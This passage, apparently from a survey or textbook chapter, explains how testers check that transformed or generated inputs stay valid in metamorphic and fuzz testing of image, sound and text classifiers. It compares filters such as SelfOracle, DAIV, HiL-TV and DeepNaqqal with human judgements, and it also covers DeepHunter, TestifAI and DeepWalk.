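Many of the wrongly rejected images were digits on a background that was not quite black. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so the autoencoder has learned to rebuild black. Suppose the strokes of a digit cover 100 of the 784 pixels, and a generator raises the other 684 from 0 to 30, a very dark grey. If the decoder still returns black, the background's squared error is 684 × 30², or about 616,000. Erasing ten white pixels from a stroke adds 10 × 255², or about 650,000. A tint that people barely notice therefore adds almost as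 much error as a gap that could turn one digit into another. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read.

It also accepted all 18 DeepXplore digits that people could not read, and so did DAIV. Some of these were almost completely black or white, and an autoencoder can probably rebuild a nearly uniform picture with little error.

On ImageNet the filters made the opposite mistake and accepted everything, including Sinvad's incoherent pizza pictures. ImageNet has more than a million varied photographs, so an autoencoder trained on them learns edges, textures and patches of colour that can be combined into almost any picture. It rebuilds a jumble of crust, cheese and unrelated objects well, because the jumble consists of the same small parts as a real photograph and the reconstruction error does not depend on whether those parts form an object. The celebrity faces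 didn't help DAIV either, because they share so many of these small features with other photographs that the scores of the two sets overlapped and no cut-off separated them well.

Neither filter checks whether the class has stayed the same. Both accepted all 74 of Sinvad's house numbers on which the assessors agreed, but only about six of these were valid and still showed a 5. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for a generator that changes the parts of an input that most influence the classifier. Automatic validators and people both accepted about 90 per cent of the inputs, but people found that only about 70 per cent had kept their class.

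Zhang and colleagues found much the same in their comparison. They applied five settings of three generators to 100 handwritten digits and 100 road scenes. Two people judged each result, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Filter | Agreement on digits (%) | Agreement on road scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 49 | 62 |
| DAIV | 51 | 60 |
| DeepSVDD | 69 | 77 |
| DeepKNN | 72 | 72 |
| Accepting everything | 84 | 75 |

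The last row is derived from the paper's figures for the share of images that people accepted. Only DeepSVDD on road scenes does better than that row, by two points. People rejected all 100 of Sinvad's road scenes because they were so blurred, but DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all 100 and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's road scenes, which people had found valid.

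### Filters that learn from people

A filter that learns from people's verdicts can match their judgement of whether an object is recognisable more closely than an autoencoder, which learns what ordinary images look like. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, which divides the validation between people and a program.

1. People label a first batch of transformed images as valid or invalid.
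2. Software computes 13 measures for every pair of source and transformed image, including structural similarity and distances between features.
3. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict the verdict from the 13 measures.
4. The program accepts its own predictions wherever its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 95 per cent.
5. People label a random selection of the remaining pairs. The program learns from these and returns to step 4, until every pair has a verdict.

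Ghobari and colleagues tested it on two collections. The first came from a company that inspects power lines and contained photographs of equipment on utility poles to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. People accepted only 54.2 per cent of these images. The second contained CIFAR-10 photographs with changes in brightness or contrast, frost or JPEG compression, which people had sorted into "car" and "not car" after at most 200 milliseconds. They gave the transformed photograph the same label as its source in 80.7 per cent of cases.

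| Images | Share that people label (%) | Correct verdicts overall (%) | Errors among the automatic verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5 | 96 | 5.0 |
| Power equipment | 43.0 | 99 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8 | 96 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1 | 99 | 5.6 |

The overall figures include the images that people labelled, which count as correct by definition. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how far a tester can trust the program alone. On CIFAR-10 the program saved little work, since people had to label four out of five images to reach 99 per cent.

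The study also shows that a single score may be only weakly related to people's verdicts. The correlation between structural similarity and those verdicts was 0.54 for the power equipment but only 0.11 for CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. For an autoencoder's reconstruction error, it was 0.02 for the power equipment and −0.09 for CIFAR-10. Ghobari and colleagues think the autoencoder needed a different design for each collection. Combining the 13 measures raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points over the best single-score filter they tested, and the rounds of labelling added another 7.5. Cut-offs don't carry over from one collection to another, so even a filter with one score needs some human labels for each new dataset.

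Maryam and colleagues propose DeepNaqqal, a filter built on VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced the network's final part with a new one that returns "valid" or "invalid", and trained only that part. Their data were the images and verdicts from Riccio and Tonella's study, plus extra pizza pictures that brought the ImageNet set to 480 images. They trained DeepNaqqal on 70 per cent of the images and tested all the filters on the rest.

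| Filter | Digits (%) | House numbers (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 |
| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 |

DeepNaqqal agreed with people more often than any other filter on all three tasks. A filter that accepted every input would have agreed with them about 96 per cent of the time on the digits and 81 per cent on the house numbers, and DeepNaqqal is the only filter in the table that exceeds both figures.

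The filter's lead disappears on images from a generator it was not trained on. Maryam and colleagues trained it on images from all generators but one, tested it on images from the remaining one, and repeated this for each generator. It averaged 96.0 per cent on digits and 81.9 per cent on house numbers, while accepting everything would have averaged 95.9 and 81.0. A tester who switches to a new generator, or to blur and rotation, should therefore collect new labels first. Every image in the study was supposed to show a 5 or a pizza, so the results may not hold for other classes.

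### A filter for text, checked in August 2026

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, filtered edited film reviews, news articles and software issue reports with two conditions. The first is that the edit must preserve meaning. A small language model estimates the probability that the source implies the edited text and the probability that the edited text implies the source, and both must exceed 0.08. The second probability is needed to detect lost details, because a text that omits a detail still follows from its source.

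The second condition concerns fluency. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case GPT-2. The edited text passes if

log(perplexity after / perplexity before) ≤ 0.3,

so the edit may raise the perplexity by up to about 35 per cent. Using the ratio avoids penalising a text that was odd from the start.

The researchers chose both limits from the shape of their own results, at the points where stricter or looser limits began to make a large difference. They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a sample of 383 edited texts. For the condition on meaning, the paper gives these counts:

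| Filter's decision | Class kept | Class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Rejected | 66 | 42 |

(The paper appears to swap the headings for the two kinds of error. The arrangement here matches the 94.7 per cent of accepted texts that, according to the paper, kept their class.)

The filter agreed with people on 74.4 per cent of these texts, less than the 82.5 per cent that accepting every text would have achieved. It still cut the share of texts with a changed class from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, but it also discarded 27 per cent of the texts that had kept their class. The filter therefore suits a tester who can easily produce more texts and wants to inspect few false alarms, but not one who wants an unbiased failure rate.

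The low limit of 0.08 also lets through some doubtful edits. One of the paper's examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The edited text meets both conditions, with an entailment score of 0.65 and a perplexity shift of 0.25, but many readers would no longer call it positive.

How well the two conditions work together depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | Accepted by the filter (%) | Accepted by people (%) |
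|---|---|---|
| A language model weakens or removes an influential word | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| A language model works in a distracting word | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Distracting word placed at the start | 47.8 | 23.9 |
| Word deleted | 37.5 | 19.3 |
| Distracting word placed at random | 31.4 | 8.6 |

People accepted a text only if it kept its class and was fluent. For the three crude edits at the bottom, the filter's acceptance rate was at least 18 points higher than people's, mainly because it missed clumsy wording. Using the filter's rate to estimate the deletion ratio would therefore give far too low a figure for these edits.

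The choice of filter can greatly change a test result. When the researchers deleted the most influential word from film reviews, DistilBERT changed its answer on 17.57 per cent of the edited texts. After filtering, only 1.71 per cent of the edited texts counted as failures. Chen and Besenk attribute the drop to invalid texts. But the filter also rejects many texts that have kept their class, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

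### Shared blind spots

A learned filter may fail on the same inputs as the classifier under test. DAIV and SelfOracle train on the classifier's training images. If the classifier misreads digits on a dark grey background because it has only seen black backgrounds, their autoencoders will reject those digits for the same reason, and the tester will never see the failures. The confidence limit in HOMRS has the same weakness.

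As with an overly strict human check, how much a filter distorts the measured failure rate depends more on which usable inputs it rejects than on how many. Suppose a classifier fails on 50 of 1,000 usable inputs, and a filter wrongly rejects 50 of the 1,000. If the filter's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, two or three of the rejected inputs will be failures and the measured rate will stay at about 5 per cent. If 30 of them are failures, the rate will drop to 20 out of 950, or 2.1 per cent, even though the filter is equally accurate in both cases.

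The comparisons with people can't show how common this is, because Riccio and Tonella, Zhang and colleagues, and Maryam and colleagues used only images that had made a classifier fail, with no passing images for comparison. Maryam and colleagues did find that the house-number filter agreed with people on fewer images when it was built on the same type of network as the classifier (76.9 per cent) than when it was built on VGG16 (85.9 per cent). Shared weaknesses would explain the difference, but so would VGG16's larger size and its earlier training on a million photographs.

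The filter and the classifier both used VGG16 for the pizza pictures, and the filter still agreed with people on 96.1 per cent of them. This only partly answers the objection. The classifier had mistaken each pizza for something else, but the filter only had to decide whether the picture showed a real object, which a network can do correctly even if it mistakes a pizza for a pie.

One reply is that many filters have an easier task than the classifier. AEON and HiL-TV receive both the source and the transformed input, so they can measure what has changed without recognising the object. Structural similarity involves no learning, so gaps in training data cannot affect it, though it has other weaknesses. Testers can also choose a filter with a different design and different training data, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Chen and Besenk used separate models to edit and check their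 texts, but they still list shared biases as a possible problem because all the models are language models.

Zhang and colleagues changed the generators so that each one searched for images that would both fool the classifier and score well with a chosen filter, and kept only images that passed the filter. People accepted between 83 and 100 per cent of the images, depending on the generator and the task, which was never less than before the change and up to 10 percentage points more. The filters therefore helped the generators produce valid images, even though the search could have exploited the filters' blind spots. However, 17 per cent of one set of digits were invalid despite a perfect score from DAIV.

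Asking people about doubtful cases doesn't remove the problem either. HiL-TV shows people an image only when the program's confidence is low, so they never see the images it misjudges with high confidence. A tester can find wrongly rejected inputs by having people recheck a random sample of the rejected ones, as with a strict human judge, and can then run the classifier on those that are usable. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the classifier would fail on 60 per cent of the wrongly rejected inputs and on 2.1 per cent of the accepted ones. A gap that large means the filter is removing inputs that expose faults. Weighting the two rates by the number of usable inputs in each group gives the true failure rate of 5 per cent.

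## Setting the strength of transformations and combining them

A filter that rejects many inputs wastes work and can hide real failures, so it helps to choose settings that make few inputs unusable. The tester must decide how strong each transformation may be and which transformations may follow one another.

### Narrowing a range by eye

The usual way to set the strength is trial and error. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test*, describe the procedure for shifting, scaling and rotating the pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing:

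1. Choose a transformation, some source images and a deliberately wide range of settings.
2. Draw random settings from the range and apply them.
3. Look for images that have lost their meaning or differ greatly from their source.
4. Narrow the range and repeat, until the lowest and highest acceptable settings are clear.

This is quick, but even if all 20 images in a sample look fine at the highest setting, up to 16 per cent of images at that setting could be unusable. The same two bounds also apply to every image, although a shift that keeps a small sandal in the frame may cut the sleeve off a coat.

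Errors in the bounds matter more when the tester searches for failures. Merlo and colleagues repeatedly rotated each training picture until the network's answer changed from correct to wrong. If the network handles a picture well, this kind of search moves towards the edge of the permitted range, where images are most likely to be unusable.

### Measuring how much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues used an experiment, rather than a tester's visual judgment, to decide how strong a transformation could be. They limited the visible change in an image rather than the transformation's settings, because the same setting, such as a given increase in brightness, affects different images differently.

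Their measure of visible change, Δ, uses two existing formulas for image quality. The first, VSNR, returns infinity if people can't see any difference between the two images. The second, VIF, estimates how much of the source's visual information survives. It returns 1 for perfect quality, less for a damaged image and more than 1 for an improved one. The rule is

Δ = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

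In the paper's examples, one altered photograph of a car scores 0.507 and a much more heavily altered one scores 0.985. The measure suits changes such as noise, blur, brightness and contrast, but not rotations and shifts, which move the content of the image.

To choose transformations, the researchers started from a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision and kept the 954 that an altered image could represent. They compared 50 common transformations with this list and ended up with eight.

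About 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then took part. Each saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and answered "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. This gave 40,000 answers for altered ImageNet photographs and 40,000 for the originals. The researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

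To find the limit for a transformation, they sorted the pairs by Δ, grouped them and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to find where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. A second limit marks where people's answers stopped matching those given for the originals. Its baseline is the least-altered 5 per cent of pairs, since people sometimes disagree even about nearly identical images.

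| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy limit | ImageNet: same-answer limit | CIFAR-10: accuracy limit | CIFAR-10: same-answer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Change to red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
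| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People tolerated far more JPEG damage in the large photographs than in the small ones, so a tester can't reuse one dataset's limit for another. The limits were more stable within ImageNet. When the researchers recalculated the curves from random subsets of 60 per cent of the images, they found no significant difference.

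The limits mark where a loss of accuracy becomes detectable, and some photographs may become unusable before that point. If people get 95 per cent of the originals right, the test can detect a drop of about 1.6 percentage points with 500 independent answers in a group, but with 50 answers the drop has to reach about 5 points. A small experiment therefore tends to allow stronger transformations. The short viewing time tends to make the limits stricter, because people would probably recognise more if they had longer to look. A classifier of car models also needs stricter limits than one that only has to recognise cars.

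Hu and colleagues then require that the classifier's accuracy does not fall while Δ stays within the limit. Software draws random settings, keeps the images within the limit and estimates the difference in accuracy from repeated samples. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the estimated loss was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. ResNet-50 failed because a classifier passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval shows no loss.

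None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The ImageNet classifiers came close, with losses of roughly half a percentage point or less. On CIFAR-10 the losses ranged from 0.8 to 8.0 points, and both the smallest and the largest came from changes in contrast. The CIFAR-10 losses are much stronger evidence of faults.

The experiment also gives a way to judge fixed severity levels. In ImageNet-C, brightness goes beyond what people tolerated, which produces false alarms, while noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of it. A benchmark that stops early can miss real weaknesses. On CIFAR-10-C's JPEG images, for example, a classifier called RLAT came first of seven, but it came fifth when ranked by loss of accuracy over the whole range that people tolerate.

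The time required is moderate. For one transformation, 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds of viewing each take about 17 minutes, not counting instructions and pauses.

### Why chains spoil inputs faster

Real photographs often have several problems at once, such as fog and camera movement, so testers also apply transformations one after another. The combination can make an image unusable even when each transformation stays within its own limit. If each of three transformations leaves 95 per cent of images usable, and the damage is independent, about 86 per cent remain usable after all three.

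The damage from one transformation often depends on the other, because the second acts on an image that the first has already degraded. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values of 145 and 180, adding 70 gives 215 and 250, and multiplying by 1.2 gives 174 and 216, so either change alone keeps them distinct. Adding 70 and then multiplying by 1.2 gives 258 and 300, which are both clipped to the maximum of 255. In the reverse order, the results after clipping are 244 and 255, so the pixels still differ, but by 11 instead of the original 35.

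Chains of transformations become long in fuzzing, where software repeatedly alters inputs to find failures. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) present a fuzzer that stores altered images and alters them again if they activate the network's neurons in new ways. They write that small changes seldom reveal failures, but large ones produce many meaningless failures.

### Rules for what may follow what

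For sound, Du and colleagues allow at most one transformation from each of the three main groups, which are volume, speed and clarity. A volume cut may precede a pitch shift, but a low-pass filter may not precede a high-pass filter, because both filters belong to the volume group. This prevents the two filters from together removing most of the speech. Compression and trimming may each appear once. By the paper's formal condition, a chain ends when it has used all three main groups, so it can have at most five steps.

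Transformations from different groups can still interact. For example, the rule permits a volume cut and added noise in either order, but the order affects the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose speech has an amplitude of 0.1 and the software adds noise with a fixed amplitude of 0.01. If the noise is added first, the ratio is 20 dB, and a later volume cut of 20 dB doesn't change it because the cut weakens both equally. If the cut comes first, it reduces the speech to an amplitude of 0.01, the same as the noise, and the ratio is 0 dB.

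DeepHunter's rule for images allows at most one geometric change per chain, because several shifts or rotations can push the object out of the frame. It allows repeated changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise, within a limit on the total. An altered image passes if either of these holds:

- fewer than a share α of its pixels have changed, by any amount
- no pixel has changed by as much as β × 255.

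The software compares the image with its source, or with a copy of the source that has undergone the same geometric change. Without the changed copy, a shift of one pixel would count as a change to almost the whole picture. If an attempt exceeds the limit, the software tries another transformation. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it returns the image it started with.

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) gives DeepHunter's default values as α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. In a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, up to 15 pixels may therefore change by any amount. If more change, each must change by less than 51, so a tester could brighten the whole digit by 30 once but not twice. The first condition doesn't always preserve the label, because 15 white pixels in the right place can close the loop of a 5 and turn it into a 6.

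The second condition can be too strict. A light fog with a brightness of 230 and an opacity of 0.3 changes pixel values of 40 and 60 to 97 and 111. Most of the contrast remains, but DeepHunter would reject the image because the darker pixel has changed by 57. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) dropped such limits from a fuzzer based on DeepHunter, arguing that strict pixel limits belong in adversarial testing and can exclude changes in light, weather, blur and sensor noise.

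Their evidence that the images remain useful is indirect. Retraining the networks on some of the images that had caused failures raised accuracy on other fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 0.37 points. Most of the altered images must therefore still carry some information about their class, though people may not be able to see it.

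Overly cautious rules can also make a fuzzer miss failures. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, DeepHunter stopped finding new neuron activity in a CIFAR-10 network after 24 batches of images. From then on it only added single steps to images it already had, and it found no failures. DeepHunter found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures in the same network when guided by other measures of neuron activity.

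### Predicting the effect of combinations with TestifAI

A tester can list every combination instead of drawing chains at random. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) treat severity levels as coordinates. If the axes are contrast, scale and blur, the point (2, 4, 2) means contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. Level 0 means the transformation is not applied. The score r at each point is the share of altered inputs that the classifier gets right.

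Three transformations with six levels each, from 0 to 5, give 6³ = 216 tests:

| Transformations applied | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 15 |
| Two | 75 |
| Three | 125 |

This count ignores the order of the transformations. If the order matters, each pair has two versions and each triple six, and the total rises to 916.

To avoid running all of these tests, Arif and colleagues estimate the triples from the smaller combinations. The simplest estimate assumes that the transformations act independently. If the classifier gets 90 per cent of images right with the first alone, 80 per cent with the second and 70 per cent with the third, it should get

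0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

of them right with all three, or about half.

A tester can check the assumption on pairs of transformations. The first two transformations score 0.9 and 0.8 separately, so their combination should score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the assumption holds. Suppose the classifier gets only 660 of 1,000 images right, a score of 0.66. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1000), or 0.014, so the result is more than four standard errors below the prediction and the two transformations probably reinforce each other. The paper combines such comparisons in a chi-squared test, which divides each difference by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up.

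Simple multiplication also counts a classifier's mistakes on unaltered images once for every transformation. The paper's object detector for road scenes scores 82.2 per cent on unaltered images (its clean score). Two harmless transformations would each leave that score unchanged, but multiplying the two scores predicts 67.6 per cent for the combination. A tester can correct for this by dividing each score by the clean score, multiplying the results together, and then multiplying by the clean score once.

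TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two transformations and uses the results to train a random forest to predict, from the severity levels, whether the classifier will be right. It then uses the forest to estimate the other 125 scores. This method does not assume that the transformations act independently, so it can account for those that reinforce each other.

Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, road scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that may or may not have the same meaning. For the questions, the severity level is the number of edits, such as swapping in a synonym or adding a typo. They also ran every combination to obtain the true scores.

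More than 90 per cent of the 216 estimates were within 0.1 of the true score. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the forest was trained on the results of 91 of the tests. If all the larger errors fell among the other 125, up to 17 per cent of those estimates could be off by more than 0.1. The paper's summary gives an error below 7 per cent for whole groups of tests, but the largest error for the group in which all three transformations are at level 3 or above was 10.9 percentage points.

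The savings are easier to establish. Skipping 125 of 216 tests cuts the work by 58 per cent. For 10,000 images, the classifier runs 910,000 times instead of 2,160,000. TestifAI can also stop a test early, once the score changes little from one batch of 100 images to the next. Stopping early raised the saving to between 61.6 and 83 per cent on the image tasks but added nothing on the questions.

Four transformations give 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 use two transformations or fewer. The errors were comparable to those with three transformations. A tester who suspects that some triples behave unusually can run a few of them and add the results to the training data. Doing so improved the estimates.

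### Whether the combined inputs are usable

An accurate estimate of the classifier's score is of little use if the images are ruined. TestifAI leaves the choice of transformations and levels to the tester, and some settings in its own evaluation are extreme. The evaluation uses DeepTest's ranges for road scenes, so level 5 includes a sixfold enlargement. The enlarged image may no longer show a car, in which case a detector that finds none is correct.

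Arif and colleagues therefore also measured the quality of the altered inputs, using Kernel Inception Distance for images and BERTScore for text. They calculated these scores for all 1,296 combinations and trained a second random forest to predict the scores from single and paired transformations. Its average error was close to zero for three tasks and about 0.1 for the other two.

The results give little support for limiting the sum of the severity levels as a way to keep inputs usable. Two versions of one photograph both had a sum of 10. The version with four transformations, at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, had a distance of 0.043 and looked valid to the researchers. The other, with three transformations, had a distance of 0.088 and looked invalid. In the same task, distances up to about 0.06 generally seemed acceptable, and some combinations with a sum of 14 stayed within that limit. Four mild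 changes can do less harm than one severe change, and a level 3 blur may do less damage than a level 3 change in contrast.

The quality scores were not reliable either. Among images with equal scores, the researchers could identify some but not others, and a few images with worse scores were easier to identify than others with better ones. One reason may be that Kernel Inception Distance compares whole sets of images. These judgements come from the researchers' own inspection, not from a test with independent viewers.

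TestifAI lets a tester combine a quality limit with a question about the classifier, such as its average score on combinations with blur above level 2 and a distance of at most 0.06. The usefulness of the answer depends on how well the limit excludes unusable images. The same kind of forest can predict other scores, so a tester could instead train one on people's verdicts. With 50 images per combination, people would check 4,550 images from the 91 smaller combinations instead of 10,800 from all 216, and the forest would estimate the deletion ratio for the other 125.

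### DeepWalk and validity by construction

Yuan and colleagues try to avoid unusable inputs by changing the content of an input instead of damaging it. Their tool, DeepWalk, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns short codes into images and a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so reliably.

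1. Train the generator on the dataset, supplying a class label with each code.
2. For a source image, search for the code from which the generator reproduces it most closely.
3. Move the code some distance in some direction, and keep the label.
4. Measure how strongly the output changes when the code changes slightly. Discard the new code if this sensitivity is higher than for any source image.
5. Generate an image from the new code.

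In pictures of border collies, moving in one direction turns the dogs from left to right, and moving in another makes standing dogs lie down. For sound, DeepWalk does the same with spectrograms. For text, a separate network first turns each sentence into a list of numbers.

The results are provably valid, as the paper's title says, only under one definition of validity and two assumptions. An input counts as valid if it lies on the manifold, the region of possible inputs that real examples of the classes occupy. The proof assumes that the random values fed to the generator follow a normal distribution, and that moving a code by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d, where L is a fixed limit.

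From these assumptions the researchers derive an upper limit on the share of valid outputs when one continuous space of codes has to cover several separate classes:

valid share ≤ exp(−(D / 2L) · √(2 ln(Kβ))).

Here K is the number of classes, β is the share of them that the outputs cover, and D is the smallest distance between two classes. If β = 1 and D / 2L = 1, the limit is 12 per cent for ten classes and 2.4 per cent for a thousand. If D / 2L is only 0.1, the limits rise to 81 and 69 per cent. A shared space therefore ruins most images only if the classes lie far apart compared with L. Yuan and colleagues argue that classes of real photographs do lie that far apart, and report that two earlier generators with a shared space produced only meaningless blocks of colour from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

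DeepWalk handles each class separately, so K is close to 1 and the limit is close to 100 per cent. Every output could therefore be valid, but the limit doesn't guarantee that any are.

The second part of the proof is that discarding sensitive codes raises the valid share if those codes are more likely than others to give invalid outputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are valid and DeepWalk discards ten, six of them invalid. Of the remaining 990, 896 are valid, so the share rises from 90 to 90.5 per cent. In the experiments DeepWalk discarded fewer than 1 per cent of its outputs, so even if every discarded output were invalid, a 90 per cent share could rise to at most 90.9 per cent.

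### Malformed images that other tools accept

The comparison with other tools exposed a simpler problem. Repeated changes can push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255. Yuan and colleagues ran four other tools on ImageNet photographs with the tools' own validity checks and no extra check on pixel values, and counted the malformed images that passed. On CIFAR-10, they also counted failures before and after removing such images:

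| Tool | Malformed ImageNet images (%) | CIFAR-10 failures, all images | CIFAR-10 failures, malformed images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0 | 21,675 | 21,675 |
| DeepHunter | 77.0 | 18,371 | 7,446 |
| DeepSmart | 77.2 | 19,196 | 10,196 |
| TensorFuzz | 54.4 | 2,726 | 1,879 |
| DeepTest | 41.2 | 2,172 | 1,007 |

DeepHunter's limit on pixel changes does not prevent this, because adding 40 to a pixel of 230 is permitted but gives 270. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is to clip every value before running the classifier. Many of the removed images would become ordinary bright or dark pictures after clipping, and some would still cause failures, so the last column probably understates what the other tools can find.

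The evidence that DeepWalk's images are recognisable comes from automatic scores and retraining rather than human judgement. Its images scored closer to real photographs than the other tools' images did, but its generator was trained to imitate those photographs, which gives it an advantage on this measure. Retraining is a more independent check. An ImageNet classifier's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 80.8 per cent after retraining on 7,000 of the failures DeepWalk found, and to 78.9 per cent after retraining on 7,455 found by DeepHunter. Accuracy fell to 72.2 per cent after retraining on DeepTest's failures, which suggests that many of those images no longer matched their labels.

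DeepWalk also gives the tester less control. One step can change the pose, background and colours together, so the tester cannot tell which change caused a failure and has no severity level to report.

Retraining a spoken-digit classifier on the failures DeepWalk found raised its accuracy from 93.96 to 94.52 per cent, which is modest support for using the altered recordings.

For text, Yuan and colleagues tested only translation. They compared each altered English sentence with the result of translating it into German and back, so the altered sentence did not have to keep the meaning of its source. For example, one source sentence led to both "a child walking to school in red" and "the girl is studying away from her". The altered sentences scored almost as high for fluency as ordinary ones (0.32 compared with 0.35). But DeepWalk treats all English sentences as a single class, so an altered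 positive review may not stay positive. To test a sentiment classifier, a tester would have to train the generator with sentiment labels and then ask people whether the new reviews match their labels.
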